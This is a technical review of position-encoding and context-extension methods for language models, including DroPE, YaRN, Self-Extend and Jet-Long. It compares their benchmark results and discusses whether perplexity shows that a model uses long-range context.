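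This slower decay gives a small gain. In models trained at 512 tokens, KERPLE's perplexity on arXiv papers fell from 5.22 at 512 tokens to 4.83 at 2K and was 4.90 at 8K. Sandwich's went from 5.27 to 5.02 and then to 5.28, while ALiBi's rose from 5.25 to 5.58. The test scored the same tokens at every length, so the early improvement in KERPLE and Sandwich must come from text beyond the training length. Their later rise suggests that attending to too many distant tokens starts to add noise.

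Sun, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer*, added decay to RoPE. Their scheme, xPos, shrinks each dimension pair's contribution to the attention score as distance grows, and shrinks the fast-rotating pairs most. Trained at 1,024 tokens, their model had a perplexity on arXiv papers of 23.31 at 1,024 tokens and 20.73 at 4,096, while RoPE's rose from 25.52 to 294.45. But at the longer lengths they also restricted attention to blocks, so no token could attend more than 1,024 positions back. They also scored separate segments, which brings back the early token curse. This is good evidence that xPos is stable inside a window, but much weaker evidence that its position signal works beyond the training length.

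The Bayesian Attention Mechanism of Bianchessi and colleagues treats the position signal as a prior, which weights tokens by distance alone, before the model takes content into account. A model with no position signal has a uniform prior, and ALiBi's prior decays exponentially with distance. The mechanism replaces both with a penalty of (t/α)^β at distance t, where each head learns α and β. ALiBi is the case β = 1. When β is between 0 and 1, the prior decays more slowly, and a negative β makes the head favour distant tokens over nearby ones. With α = 100 and β = −1, for example, a token 10 positions back has a penalty of 10 and a token 1,000 positions back has a penalty of only 0.1.

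A head like that doesn't meet the condition of Qin and colleagues, because its factors approach 1 and their sum grows with the text. It needs some other protection against dilution, so Bianchessi and colleagues add Scalable Softmax. Their model had 120 million parameters and was trained on lengths of 512 tokens. It found a five-digit number in filler text every time at up to 32,000 tokens and more than 80 percent of the time at about 250,000. ALiBi did far worse on this task at long lengths, although its perplexity was similar. The percentages are rough because the task was easy and there were only 20 texts per length, but the gap between the schemes is large. A model can therefore keep its perplexity stable without ignoring distant text.

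### Why models without a position signal train more slowly

If explicit position signals cause the trouble, a developer could train a model without them. Such NoPE models have never become popular, partly because they tend to learn more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues at Sakana AI and the University of Oxford trained two models of half a billion parameters on the same 16 billion tokens. The RoPE model reached a validation perplexity of 21.72 and the NoPE model 23.77 (lower is better).

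Their explanation starts from an extreme case, a text made of one repeated token. Without a position signal, all the keys are identical, so each token spreads its attention evenly over the earlier ones. The gradients for the query and key matrices are then exactly zero, so training on this text can't teach the model where to attend. With RoPE, the rotation alone makes the scores differ, so the gradients are not zero.

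Real text is less uniform, but a new model's token vectors are small random numbers and therefore fairly close together. Gelberg and colleagues define the positional bias of a head as

A = (1/T) · Σ_i Σ_{j≤i} c_ij · w_ij

where T is the length of the text, w_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, and the c_ij describe a pattern such as "attend to the previous token" and sum to zero for each i. Even attention gives A = 0. They prove that if the token vectors of an untrained NoPE model differ by at most a small ε, then in every layer both A and its gradient are at most a constant times ε. The signal that would teach a head to follow a positional pattern is therefore weak throughout the network. When they measured these gradients in untrained models, RoPE's were larger in every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

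The theorem covers only the start of training, so it explains slow early progress better than a lasting disadvantage. After about 100 billion tokens, the NoPE model of Wang and colleagues almost matched its RoPE counterpart at the training length, so the gap between them may well shrink as training goes on.

### Deleting RoPE after it has done its work

DroPE, the method that Gelberg and colleagues built on this idea, keeps RoPE for most of pretraining and then removes it, so every layer stops rotating its queries and keys. This breaks the heads that relied on rotation, so the model trains for a while longer at its original length, a step called recalibration. The model can still infer token order indirectly from the causal mask.

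In their main experiment, they trained a half-billion-parameter model with RoPE for 14 billion tokens, then deleted RoPE and recalibrated the model on the last 2 billion tokens. Validation perplexity ended at 21.73, against 21.72 for the model that kept RoPE throughout. Deleting RoPE halfway through training gave 22.42. A developer who plans to delete RoPE can therefore do so without extra training and with almost no increase in perplexity at the training length.

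A model without rotary position embeddings has no angles that can leave the trained range, but its attention still becomes diluted as the text gets longer. Gelberg and colleagues correct this by sharpening attention with a factor tuned to give the lowest perplexity on held-out texts of the target length. For the half-billion-parameter model, the best factor was 1 + 0.412 · ln(s), where s is the target length divided by the training length. At twice the training length, the factor is about 1.29.

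They then compared DroPE with the rescaling methods on the three retrieval tasks at twice the training length. Each text contained four seven-digit numbers hidden among essays. The table repeats the two best rescaling results, in percent, for comparison.

| Model, trained at 1,024 tokens | Several facts, several questions | One fact among many keys | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
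| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi from the start | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

All the models saw the same number of training tokens, so this is the cleanest comparison in the paper. ALiBi's scores are close to zero, consistent with the receptive-field analysis. DroPE leads in every column, but its lead over the NoPE model on the last two tasks is small and, with 500 trials, could be chance. Most of DroPE's advantage over the other models on those tasks seems to come from having no position signal. On the first task DroPE scores three times as high as the NoPE model, perhaps because pretraining with RoPE made it a better model in general.

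### Recalibrating models that already exist

Gelberg and colleagues also applied DroPE to finished models. SmolLM-360M, which has a training length of 2,048 tokens, is the clearest test of whether a model can reach distant text. The table shows how often it found one hidden number, averaged over all depths. The first row is the calculated maximum for a model that reads only the latest 2,048 tokens.

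| SmolLM-360M | 2 × training length | 4 × | 8 × |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only recent text (calculated) | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

YaRN stays close to the calculated row at every length. At eight times the training length, DroPE finds the number slightly more than half the time, about four times the calculated rate, so it must often retrieve the number from text that a recent window would have cut off.

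The gains are smaller on realistic documents. The next table gives averages over several tasks that require long texts, mostly question answering and summarisation.

| Model | Unmodified | NTK-aware | YaRN | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M, five tasks | 3.0 | 17.1 | 19.9 | 30.5 |
| SmolLM-1.7B, three tasks | 3.1 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, three tasks | 20.0 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 26.1 |

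One of the five tasks in the first row is the hidden-number test, which accounts for half of DroPE's lead over YaRN. The other four are from LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. On the whole of LongBench, DroPE scores 13.8, YaRN 13.1 and NTK-aware scaling 12.2, so DroPE's lead over YaRN shrinks to 0.7.

The absolute scores are also low. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, DroPE scored 7.9 with SmolLM-360M and 12.9 with Llama 2 7B. These small or old models would struggle with such questions at any length, so it is hard to tell whether the low scores come from poor use of long text or from poor reasoning.

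Results by document length are more encouraging for DroPE, with its advantage appearing where the context is extended furthest. On MultiFieldQA, another set of questions about long documents, SmolLM-360M scored slightly lower with DroPE than with YaRN on texts of up to 4K tokens (32.8 against 34.0) but much higher on texts between 8K and 16K (30.1 against 20.1).

### What recalibration costs

Gelberg and colleagues used 20 billion tokens of extra training for SmolLM-1.7B and Llama 2 7B. For SmolLM-360M they tried about 30, 60 and 120 billion, or 5 to 20 percent of its original 600 billion. That model recovered more than 95 percent of its earlier benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens, and after the longest run it averaged 53.4 on six standard tests, slightly above its earlier 53.1.

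The twenty billion tokens used for recalibration may not be fewer than long-text fine-tuning requires, since Nvidia used fewer for Nemotron Nano 2. But recalibrating at a length of 4K tokens takes a sixteenth of the attention computation per token that training at 64K takes, and it needs long documents only to tune the sharpening factor.

The SmolLM-360M runs also needed QKNorm, which normalises the queries and keys before their dot product. Gelberg and colleagues tested three learning rates with and without it. At the highest rate, training without QKNorm became unstable and ended with a loss of 6.33, against 2.50 with it. At the two lower rates, the model did slightly better without it. QKNorm is therefore not the source of the gains, but it allows faster training. It also changes the model's architecture as well as its weights.

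The comparison for the finished models is also slightly uneven, because the DroPE versions were trained on billions more tokens, while the RoPE versions were the original models with rescaled frequencies. The extra training probably explains little of the gap on long text, since scores at the training length barely changed, but training a RoPE model on the same extra tokens would have settled the question.

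### Uses in 2026

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested DroPE on a model that mixes attention layers with recurrent layers, which pass a running summary from one token to the next. The developers extended its context by training on another 100 billion tokens of long documents, once with RoPE removed and once with another position strategy. Both versions did well, but the one without RoPE was clearly better at the longest lengths, so they used it for the released model. They attribute the result partly to the recurrent layers, which carry their own position information. This supports removing RoPE, but it doesn't test whether recalibration at the original length is enough, because the model was trained on long text.

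*Reversible Foundations* (2026) includes DroPE in the training recipe for a 120-billion-parameter model, with QKNorm and recalibration at the original length. The model is more than 15 times the size of the largest one that Gelberg and colleagues tested.

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) continues training a SmolLM3-3B checkpoint that was pretrained at a length of 4,096 tokens. The extra training uses the same length and lasts for about 1 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Llama 2 7B received for DroPE. It adds dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage it from relying too heavily on any one of them.

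## Which fixes work best, and how close do they come to training on long texts?

Comparing fixes fairly requires the same model, text lengths and scoring procedure, because changing any of these can affect a result more than the choice of fix does. Most papers test one new method on one or two models. Two broader comparisons, from 2024 and 2026, hold these conditions fixed, but their results differ greatly for NTK scaling, which slows the rotation of the RoPE pairs by raising the base.

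### Llama 2, from 4K to 32K

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* compares ten extended versions of Llama 2 7B, which has a training length of 4K tokens. Three use training-free methods, and the researchers trained the other seven further on one billion tokens from a mix that favours long documents. They kept the training settings largely the same across methods. The table gives results for all three training-free methods and three of the fine-tuned ones. The perplexity and RULER scores are for 32K tokens, eight times the training length. LongBench documents average about 7K tokens and were truncated to 4K for the unmodified model.

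| Version of Llama 2 7B | PG-19 perplexity | RULER | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, reading 4K | 6.30 | – | 32.9 |
| NTK scaling, no training | 14.52 | 0.7 | 25.5 |
| LM-Infinite, no training | 6.71 | 12.3 | 25.8 |
| Self-Extend, no training | 6.11 | 29.5 | 33.6 |
| YaRN, fine-tuned | 5.93 | 37.0 | 33.5 |
| Position interpolation, fine-tuned | 5.95 | 57.7 | 33.5 |
| NTK scaling, fine-tuned | 5.79 | 59.4 | 35.3 |

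Self-Extend is the only training-free method that gives a lower perplexity than running the model on just the latest 4K tokens. On RULER, it scores half as high as fine-tuned NTK scaling. LM-Infinite found a single hidden number 7.8 percent of the time. Nearly half of its RULER average comes from one task, naming the most frequent words in a text, which a model can often do from a sample of it.

The study probably understates what Self-Extend can do. It used a group size of 64 at every length, while the rule in *LLM Maybe LongLM* requires only 32 for a 32K text. The oversized groups also hurt performance on texts the model could already handle. At 4K tokens, Self-Extend lowered the RULER score from 80.9 to 65.0.

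The fine-tuned NTK model did worse than the unmodified model on LongBench's two code-completion tasks, scoring 56.8 and 49.1 against 68.2 and 61.7. Self-Extend stayed close to the unmodified model, at 68.5 and 60.0. Only 4.5 percent of the fine-tuning data was code, which may explain the fine-tuned model's lower scores.

### Qwen3, from 32K to 128K

Tang and colleagues compared their own method, Jet-Long, with four others on the Qwen3 base models. They used one configuration of each competing method for all lengths. The table gives perplexity on PG-19 beyond the training length of 32K tokens. The unmodified models reach perplexities between 71 and 105 at 128K tokens.

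| Method | 1.7B: 64K | 96K | 128K | 4B: 64K | 96K | 128K | 8B: 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic NTK | 12.48 | 14.75 | 16.31 | 11.43 | 12.88 | 13.93 | 9.17 | 10.22 | 10.50 |
| YaRN | 16.45 | 15.31 | 14.45 | 13.33 | 13.48 | 12.98 | 10.75 | 10.69 | 10.16 |
| Dual Chunk Attention | 11.65 | 11.78 | 11.59 | 9.74 | 9.89 | 9.76 | 8.70 | 8.81 | 8.68 |
| Self-Extend | 11.74 | 11.83 | 11.51 | 9.87 | 9.94 | 9.63 | 8.77 | 8.80 | 8.55 |
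| Jet-Long | 11.53 | 11.65 | 11.41 | 9.67 | 9.81 | 9.62 | 8.63 | 8.71 | 8.51 |

Up to 32K tokens, Dynamic NTK and Jet-Long leave the model unchanged, and Dual Chunk Attention's perplexity differs by at most 0.01. Self-Extend raises perplexity by up to 0.2. YaRN does the most harm on the 1.7B model, where it nearly doubles perplexity at 16K, from 11.59 to 22.28.

Beyond 32K, the three methods that reuse trained positions clearly beat the two that rescale frequencies. The differences among those three are too small to rank them. At 128K, Jet-Long leads Self-Extend by only 0.10, 0.01 and 0.04, on a small sample of text.

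RULER distinguishes between the methods better. The first three columns of the next table show scores averaged over six lengths from 4K to 128K, and the last shows the 8B model's score at 64K.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 8B at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.9 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 64.4 |
| YaRN | 53.0 | 70.1 | 78.5 | 67.5 |
| Dual Chunk Attention | 67.8 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 65.7 |
| Dynamic NTK | 69.1 | 79.8 | 83.5 | 75.4 |
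| Self-Extend | 67.9 | 80.8 | 84.7 | 76.6 |
| Jet-Long | 73.9 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 82.7 |

As with the perplexity averages, four of the six lengths lie within the training length, so the averages include harm from YaRN that a user could avoid by switching it off for short texts. They also understate Jet-Long's advantage on long texts. On the 8B model, Jet-Long beats Self-Extend by 2.0 points on average but by 6.1 points at 64K. Five of those 6.1 points come from two tasks that require finding one item among many similar ones. On the three tasks that require finding a single fact, every fix scored at least 96 percent, so an easy retrieval test could not have ranked them.

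Tang and colleagues built the winning method, Jet-Long, and also chose the settings for its rivals, which can affect the size of its lead. They reran two of the rivals on the 1.7B model with one alternative setting each. A smaller group size for Self-Extend cut Jet-Long's lead from 10.3 points to 6.4 at 64K and from 9.7 to 5.8 at 128K. They did not report a similar check for YaRN.

Jet-Long's lead also shrinks on other tests. On the part of the HELMET benchmark where the model must answer questions from retrieved passages, Jet-Long averaged 51.1 across the three sizes and Self-Extend averaged 51.0. With the chat version of Qwen3-8B, Dynamic NTK had the best RULER score at 64K, 77.6 against Jet-Long's 74.9. At 128K, Jet-Long and Self-Extend were about even, at 68.9 and 68.5. Jet-Long is probably the best of the five overall, but for a user of that chat model, the choice between it and Self-Extend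 depends mostly on speed and convenience.

### Llama 3 and Qwen3-30B

Tang and colleagues also ran RULER on the base version of Llama 3 8B, whose training length of 8K tokens allows larger extension factors. Each score is an average over three sets of test examples, whose scores differed by at most about 3 points. The unmodified model scores 91.5 at 8K and almost zero at every longer length listed below.

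| Llama 3 8B | 16K (×2) | 32K (×4) | 64K (×8) | 96K (×12) | 128K (×16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 57.3 | 37.8 | 31.9 | 26.2 | 12.2 |
| Dual Chunk Attention | 69.5 | 56.2 | 30.3 | 16.3 | 12.3 |
| Dynamic NTK | 84.3 | 65.0 | 28.9 | 19.3 | 11.6 |
| Self-Extend, groups of 32 | 81.5 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 47.9 | 31.9 |
| Jet-Long | 87.0 | 73.2 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 43.9 |

Jet-Long and Self-Extend are level at 32K and 64K, and Jet-Long scores higher at 128K. Poorly trained large distances can't fully explain Self-Extend's score of 14.6 with groups of 19, because Jet-Long, with groups of 16, uses slightly more of the trained range. The two methods also differ in the size of the exact window and in how they join it to the grouped range, but Tang and colleagues did not test those differences separately.

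The largest model in the comparison is Qwen3-30B, with its training length of 256K tokens.

| Qwen3-30B | 256K | 512K (×2) | 1M (×4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Dual Chunk Attention | 75.4 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| Dynamic NTK | 74.9 | 69.8 | 53.0 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

At 512K tokens the unmodified model scores higher than both YaRN and Dual Chunk Attention, so a badly matched fix can be worse than none when doubling the context length. At one million tokens all four fixes more than halve the gap to the score at 256K, and Jet-Long scores 6.3 points higher than YaRN.

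### Why NTK scaling failed on Llama 2

Untrained NTK scaling scored 0.7 on RULER in *A Controlled Study* but 83.5 on Qwen3-8B in the 2026 comparison. Part of the gap comes from averaging, since the 83.5 includes short texts, but much of it remains at 64K, where the method scored 75.4.

The extension factor is one reason. The Llama 2 result is for a factor of 8, and the Qwen3 tests stop at 4. On Llama 3 8B, Dynamic NTK also falls steeply, from 84.3 at a factor of 2 to 28.9 at 8. But the factor can't be the whole reason, because Llama 2 does much worse at the same factors, scoring 44.5 at a factor of 2, 14.8 at 4 and 0.7 at 8.

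The way each team set the scale explains little. Both raised it with the length of the text by the same kind of rule,

t = a · ℓ/L − (a − 1)

where ℓ is the length of the text, L the training length and a a constant. The settings in *A Controlled Study* correspond to a = 2 for the untrained Llama 2 model, so t is 15 at 32K. Tang and colleagues used the implementation in Hugging Face's software library with a = 4, so t is 13 at 128K. Under these settings, Llama 2's slow pairs stay within their trained angles up to about 29,600 tokens and Qwen3's up to about 167,000. Llama 2 was therefore slightly out of range at 32K, but it was within range at 8K and 16K, where its RULER score had already collapsed.

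Other scales did not work well either. Among the values of t tested on the first two books of PG-19, t = 15 gave the lowest perplexity at 32K, 20.2. Halving t gave 72.6 and doubling it gave 40.1, while the unmodified model scored 7.7 at 4K. Two books are a small sample, but the differences are large.

A more promising explanation is the RoPE base, which is 10,000 in Llama 2, 500,000 in Llama 3 and 1,000,000 in Qwen3. NTK scaling slows later pairs more than earlier ones, and a larger base puts a pair of a given speed earlier in the order, so that pair slows less. With 64 pairs per head and t = 15, a pair that completes a turn every 628 tokens slows by a factor of about 4.0 with Llama 2's base, 2.6 with Llama 3's and 2.5 with Qwen3's. Newer models therefore lose less of the position information that such pairs carry.

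The newer models differ in many other ways. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, for instance, and a better model may tolerate more disturbance. Neither study varied the base while holding the rest of the model fixed, so how much the base contributed is unknown.

### Training on long text

Tang and colleagues did not compare Jet-Long with the same model trained on long text. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *EngGPT2*, while building a model for the Italian company Engineering Group. They pretrained the model on 2.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then trained it on sequences of 32,768 from about half of a 50-billion-token collection. The long-text stage took roughly 2,000 of the project's 250,000 GPU-hours.

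Ciarfaglia and colleagues used YaRN to extend two versions of a model to 64K tokens. They applied a factor of 16 to the version from before the long-text training stage and a factor of 2 to the version from after it. On RULER, the first version's accuracy fell sharply as texts grew from 4K to 64K tokens. The second was substantially more accurate at every length, though Ciarfaglia and colleagues still call its performance relatively limited.

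Ciarfaglia and colleagues conclude that changing the position signal is not enough by itself. This is convincing for YaRN at a factor of 16, and it agrees with the 12.2 percent that YaRN scored on Llama 3 at the same factor. But the experiment changed both the training and the YaRN factor, and at 4K tokens the first model ran with a factor of 16 that it didn't need. On Llama 3 8B, YaRN cut the RULER score at 4K from 93.4 to 77.1, so this setting probably explains some of the gap they found on short texts.

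### Training on short text with altered positions

Developers can also avoid training on long sequences by giving short ones position numbers from a long text. *EndPrompt* (2026) uses a simple version of this method. It gives a short text its normal positions, starting from 0, then appends a phrase such as "This is the end of text, please pay attention here" and numbers the phrase's tokens as if they stood at the end of a 64K text.

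With 8,000 tokens of text, a closing phrase of 10 tokens and a target of 65,536, the model trains on distances from 0 to 7,999 and from 57,527 to 65,535, but on none in between. The method relies on position interpolation to fill the gap, because slower rotation makes the attention score change more smoothly with distance.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on one billion tokens in this way and compared it with versions fine-tuned on 64K sequences. The table gives RULER scores. The 64K scores are calculated from the published averages over five lengths and the scores at the other four.

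| Llama 3 8B, extended to 64K by training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndPrompt | 90.9 | 87.1 | 83.3 | 75.2 | 43.7 | 76.0 |
| LongLoRA | 83.5 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 70.3 | 54.8 | 73.0 |
| Recipe from *A Controlled Study* | 82.4 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 72.2 |
| Full-length fine-tuning | 83.0 | 78.9 | 69.9 | 64.6 | 49.7 | 69.2 |

*EndPrompt* presents its average as evidence that training need not use full-length sequences. The average favours it because of its scores at 32K and below, but at 64K, the length the training was for, it scores lowest of the four. PoSE, an older method with the same aim, splits each sequence into chunks and inserts jumps between their position numbers. It averaged 78.9, higher than EndPrompt, and a combination of the two averaged 79.4.

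EndPrompt saves a moderate amount of memory and time compared with full-length fine-tuning. At 64K, it needed 36.5 GB of memory instead of 76.0 GB and trained 1.41 times as fast.

On the same base model, Jet-Long, which needs no training, averages 80.4 over the same five lengths and scores 57.6 at 64K, both higher than the corresponding figures in the table. This comparison needs caution because different teams ran the tests, and even at 4K the fully fine-tuned model scores 10 points below what Tang and colleagues measured for the unmodified one. Either the fine-tuning damaged the model or the two test procedures differ. The comparison still suggests that one billion tokens of fine-tuning is not a hard standard for a training-free method to match on Llama 3.

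In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) draw random positions for each short training text from a longer range, sort them so that the tokens keep their order, and apply YaRN. The range grows during training. In one of their tests, the model must use three linked facts hidden in PG-19 text to say where an object was before it reached a given place. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has a training length of 32K, on 4,000 such examples of up to 8K tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the first column for examples without filler text.

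| Qwen2.5-7B | No filler | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.3 | 23.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| No fine-tuning, YaRN | 19.7 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning with YaRN | 87.2 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 67.2 |
| Randomized YaRN | 89.5 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 83.9 |

The first two rows don't support Mehta and colleagues' inference that YaRN does little without training, because the model also failed when there was no filler. It could not do the task at any length, and a position fix would not have taught it to.

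The fine-tuned rows are more useful. At a factor of 4, randomised positions raised accuracy from 63.0 to 83.9 percent without any long training texts. At a factor of 2, ordinary fine-tuning on short examples did just as well. The effect was much smaller on questions about real documents. For documents of 64K to 128K tokens, randomised positions scored 38.5 percent and fine-tuning with YaRN scored 36.9 percent, a difference of one question out of 65.

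### Some models are harder to extend

The base model may limit what either kind of method can do. EndPrompt averaged 76.0 on RULER with Llama 3 8B but 45.8 with Llama 2 7B. To look for architectural reasons, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, pretrained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then continued training each on 10 billion tokens in 64K sequences. Only the architecture and the pretraining length differed by design. The models' scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 on HELMET at 32K, and from 44.7 to 67.7 on RULER.

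They studied four choices that appear in the Llama, Qwen or Olmo models:

- Normalising queries and keys before attention, together with the placement of the other normalisation steps, had the largest effect. Switching the Olmo 3 architecture to a more conventional arrangement raised its HELMET score by 6 points.
- Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory, lowered scores more as more heads shared them.
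- Sliding windows, which limit some layers to the latest 4K tokens, cost 1 to 2 points on average.
- Pretraining on 4K sequences instead of 8K also cost 1 to 2 points.

Scores fell far more when a model combined several of these choices. Sliding windows lowered scores by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by 9 points on average in models with it. The number of these choices in a model accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores. The Llama 3 architecture was among the best, which may partly explain why extension recipes developed on Llama models work poorly on others.

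Even after 50 billion tokens of long-text training, the worst architecture scored below what the Llama architecture had reached after one billion. Results on short text were weak predictors of long-text performance. Pretraining loss explained only 29 percent of the variation in later HELMET scores.

Bertsch and colleagues extended every model by training, so their results don't directly measure training-free fixes. But those fixes depend on the same attention layers, so a method that does well on Llama 3 may do less well on other models. The query and key normalisation that DroPE used on SmolLM-360M could hurt performance in a similar way.

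### Factors of 2, 4 and 8

Jet-Long covers the widest range of models, so it gives the most consistent view of how accuracy falls as the extension factor increases. The table shows RULER scores, and the second column is the unmodified model at its training length.

| Model with Jet-Long | Training length | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (8K) | 91.5 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 57.6 | 43.9 |
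| Qwen3-1.7B chat (32K) | 63.9 | 54.9 | 48.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B chat (32K) | 77.6 | 74.9 | 68.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B (256K) | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 | – | – |

At a factor of 2, these models keep between 86 and 97 percent of their score. In the one close comparison available, training on long texts adds little at this factor. *A Controlled Study* took the Llama 2 model that it had fine-tuned at 32K, raised the NTK scale and ran it at 64K without further training. It scored 46.3 on RULER. A version fine-tuned at 64K scored 49.3, but it needed more than one billion training tokens. A developer who wants to double a recent model's context can probably skip the training, provided the fix doesn't change how the model processes short texts.

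At a factor of 4, the models keep between 75 and 89 percent of their RULER scores. Some of that loss would occur anyway, because RULER gets harder with length. Qwen3-1.7B falls from 81.5 at 4K to 63.9 at 32K, although both lengths are within its training length. The choice of method also matters much more at this factor. On Llama 3 8B, scores range from 37.8 with YaRN to 73.4 with Self-Extend.

Llama 3 8B is the only recent model with results at eight times its training length, where it keeps 63 percent of its score with Jet-Long. On Llama 2, the best training-free method reached half the score of fine-tuning. The rough comparison on Llama 3 suggests that this gap has narrowed or closed, but none of these studies ran both kinds of method on one model under one protocol. Until one does, a developer who needs eight times the training length and has the hardware and documents to train should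 not count on a training-free fix instead.

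## Does low perplexity show that a model uses the whole text?

On Qwen3-8B at 64K tokens, Jet-Long and Dual Chunk Attention differ by less than 1 percent in perplexity but by 17 points on RULER. This can happen because perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens depend on distant text.

Suppose one token in 50 depends on distant text. These tokens have an average loss (the negative log-probability the model gives them) of 2.0 with that text and 4.0 without it. All other tokens have an average loss of 2.0 either way. With the whole text available, perplexity is e^2.0, or 7.39. If a fix cuts the model off from the distant text, the average loss rises to (49 × 2.0 + 4.0)/50, or 2.04, and perplexity rises to 7.69. That is an increase of only 4 percent, even though the typical probability the model gives the tokens that depend on distant text has fallen from 13.5 percent to 1.8 percent.

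If a share f of the tokens each lose an average of g nats of log-probability, perplexity grows by a factor of e^(f·g). When f·g is 0.04, perplexity rises by about 4 percent, which is easy to miss because it is smaller than the bump in the Qwen3 scores at 32K. The model could also offset this loss completely by predicting every token slightly better from nearby text, by 0.04 nats on average.

One token in 50 is a plausible order of magnitude. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, the best fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B had a loss on PG-19 that fell by about 0.09 per token as its context grew from 4K to 32K tokens. If the whole reduction came from tokens like those in the example, they would make up about 4 percent of the text.

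### Which tokens benefit from distant text

Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, looked for such tokens in PG-19. They studied the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that reads up to 8,192 tokens. Its top two layers cluster queries and keys by content, and each query can attend to keys in its cluster, however far away they are. The other 20 layers attend only to nearby text. For comparison, the researchers replaced the clustering heads with heads that attend only to the previous 256 tokens. They scored 220,000 tokens, all near the end of the input so that each had the full context before it.

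The Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped improving at about 2K tokens of context, and the modified model's began to flatten at about 1K. The gap between the two models hardly changed with context length, so most of the Routing Transformer's advantage came from better predictions based on nearby text.

Some groups of tokens did benefit from more context:

- About 10 percent of the scored tokens had last appeared more than 2K tokens earlier. Their perplexity kept falling up to the full 8K.
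- The later pieces of words that the tokeniser splits, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero", improved up to about 5K.
- Rare tokens improved slightly, from a perplexity of about 1,200 with 2K of context to 1,180 with 5K, but were back at 1,200 with longer contexts.

Novels and other continuous books gained more from longer context than magazines and reference works did, with perplexity levelling off at about 5K tokens. The model also learned to count chapters. Sun and colleagues changed one novel's "Chapter IV" heading to "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens before the real "Chapter V". The loss on the real numeral rose by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

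Sun and colleagues then altered the distant text. Shuffling up to 6K earlier tokens, or replacing them with a passage from another book, had almost no effect on overall perplexity as long as the latest 2K tokens stayed intact. Shuffling even lowered it slightly. But tokens that the model could copy only from far back got harder to predict, so the model had retained some information about which words had appeared, though much less about their order. When the researchers pasted an exact copy of the target passage more than 2K tokens back, the model could no longer use it.

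In a last test, the models had to pick the true continuation of a passage from six candidates of 128 tokens each. Extending the context beyond 2K tokens did not improve accuracy. The Routing Transformer had much lower perplexity than the modified model but was no more accurate.

The 2K limit probably applies only to models like these, which could attend to distant text in only two layers. The fine-tuned Llama 2 model kept improving beyond 32K. But damaging distant text is a useful test for any model. It changes neither the model nor the tokens it has to predict, so any rise in perplexity must come from the damage.

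### Llama 2 with 4K tokens

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares three models that accept more than 100,000 tokens with the original Llama 2 7B. On 50 books from PG-19, the long-context models read chunks of 76K tokens, while Llama 2 predicted each token from the previous 4K. The paper reports average loss as perplexity, so the table shows the exponential of its figures. In the retrieval test, the model has to find one cat's name in a list of the names of 3,200 people and their cats, about 76K tokens long. The last column gives scores on questions about stories of 64K to 128K tokens.

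| Model | PG-19 perplexity | Cat names retrieved | Story questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN 7B (fine-tuned) | 6.54 | 6.5% | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, 4K tokens only | 6.92 | – | – |
| LongLoRA 7B (fine-tuned) | 7.40 | 48.5% | 23.2 |
| Yi 6B | 7.92 | 38.0% | 21.3 |

YaRN had the best perplexity and by far the worst retrieval. Llama 2 beat two of the long-context models while reading about a twentieth as much text at a time.

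The comparison has two weaknesses. Yi has its own tokeniser, so its perplexity is not comparable with the others. Llama 2 had an easier scoring procedure, because its sliding window avoids the "early token curse", the higher loss on tokens with little text before them. But this advantage seems too small to explain LongLoRA's whole deficit. Only about 5 percent of the tokens in a full chunk have fewer than 4K tokens before them, so their average loss would have to be about 1.3 higher than with a full window.

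Hu and colleagues' results show that a model can reach a competitive perplexity on books without seeing anything more than 4K tokens back. They also conclude that perplexity does not correlate with the ability to understand long text, but three long-context models are too few to establish that.

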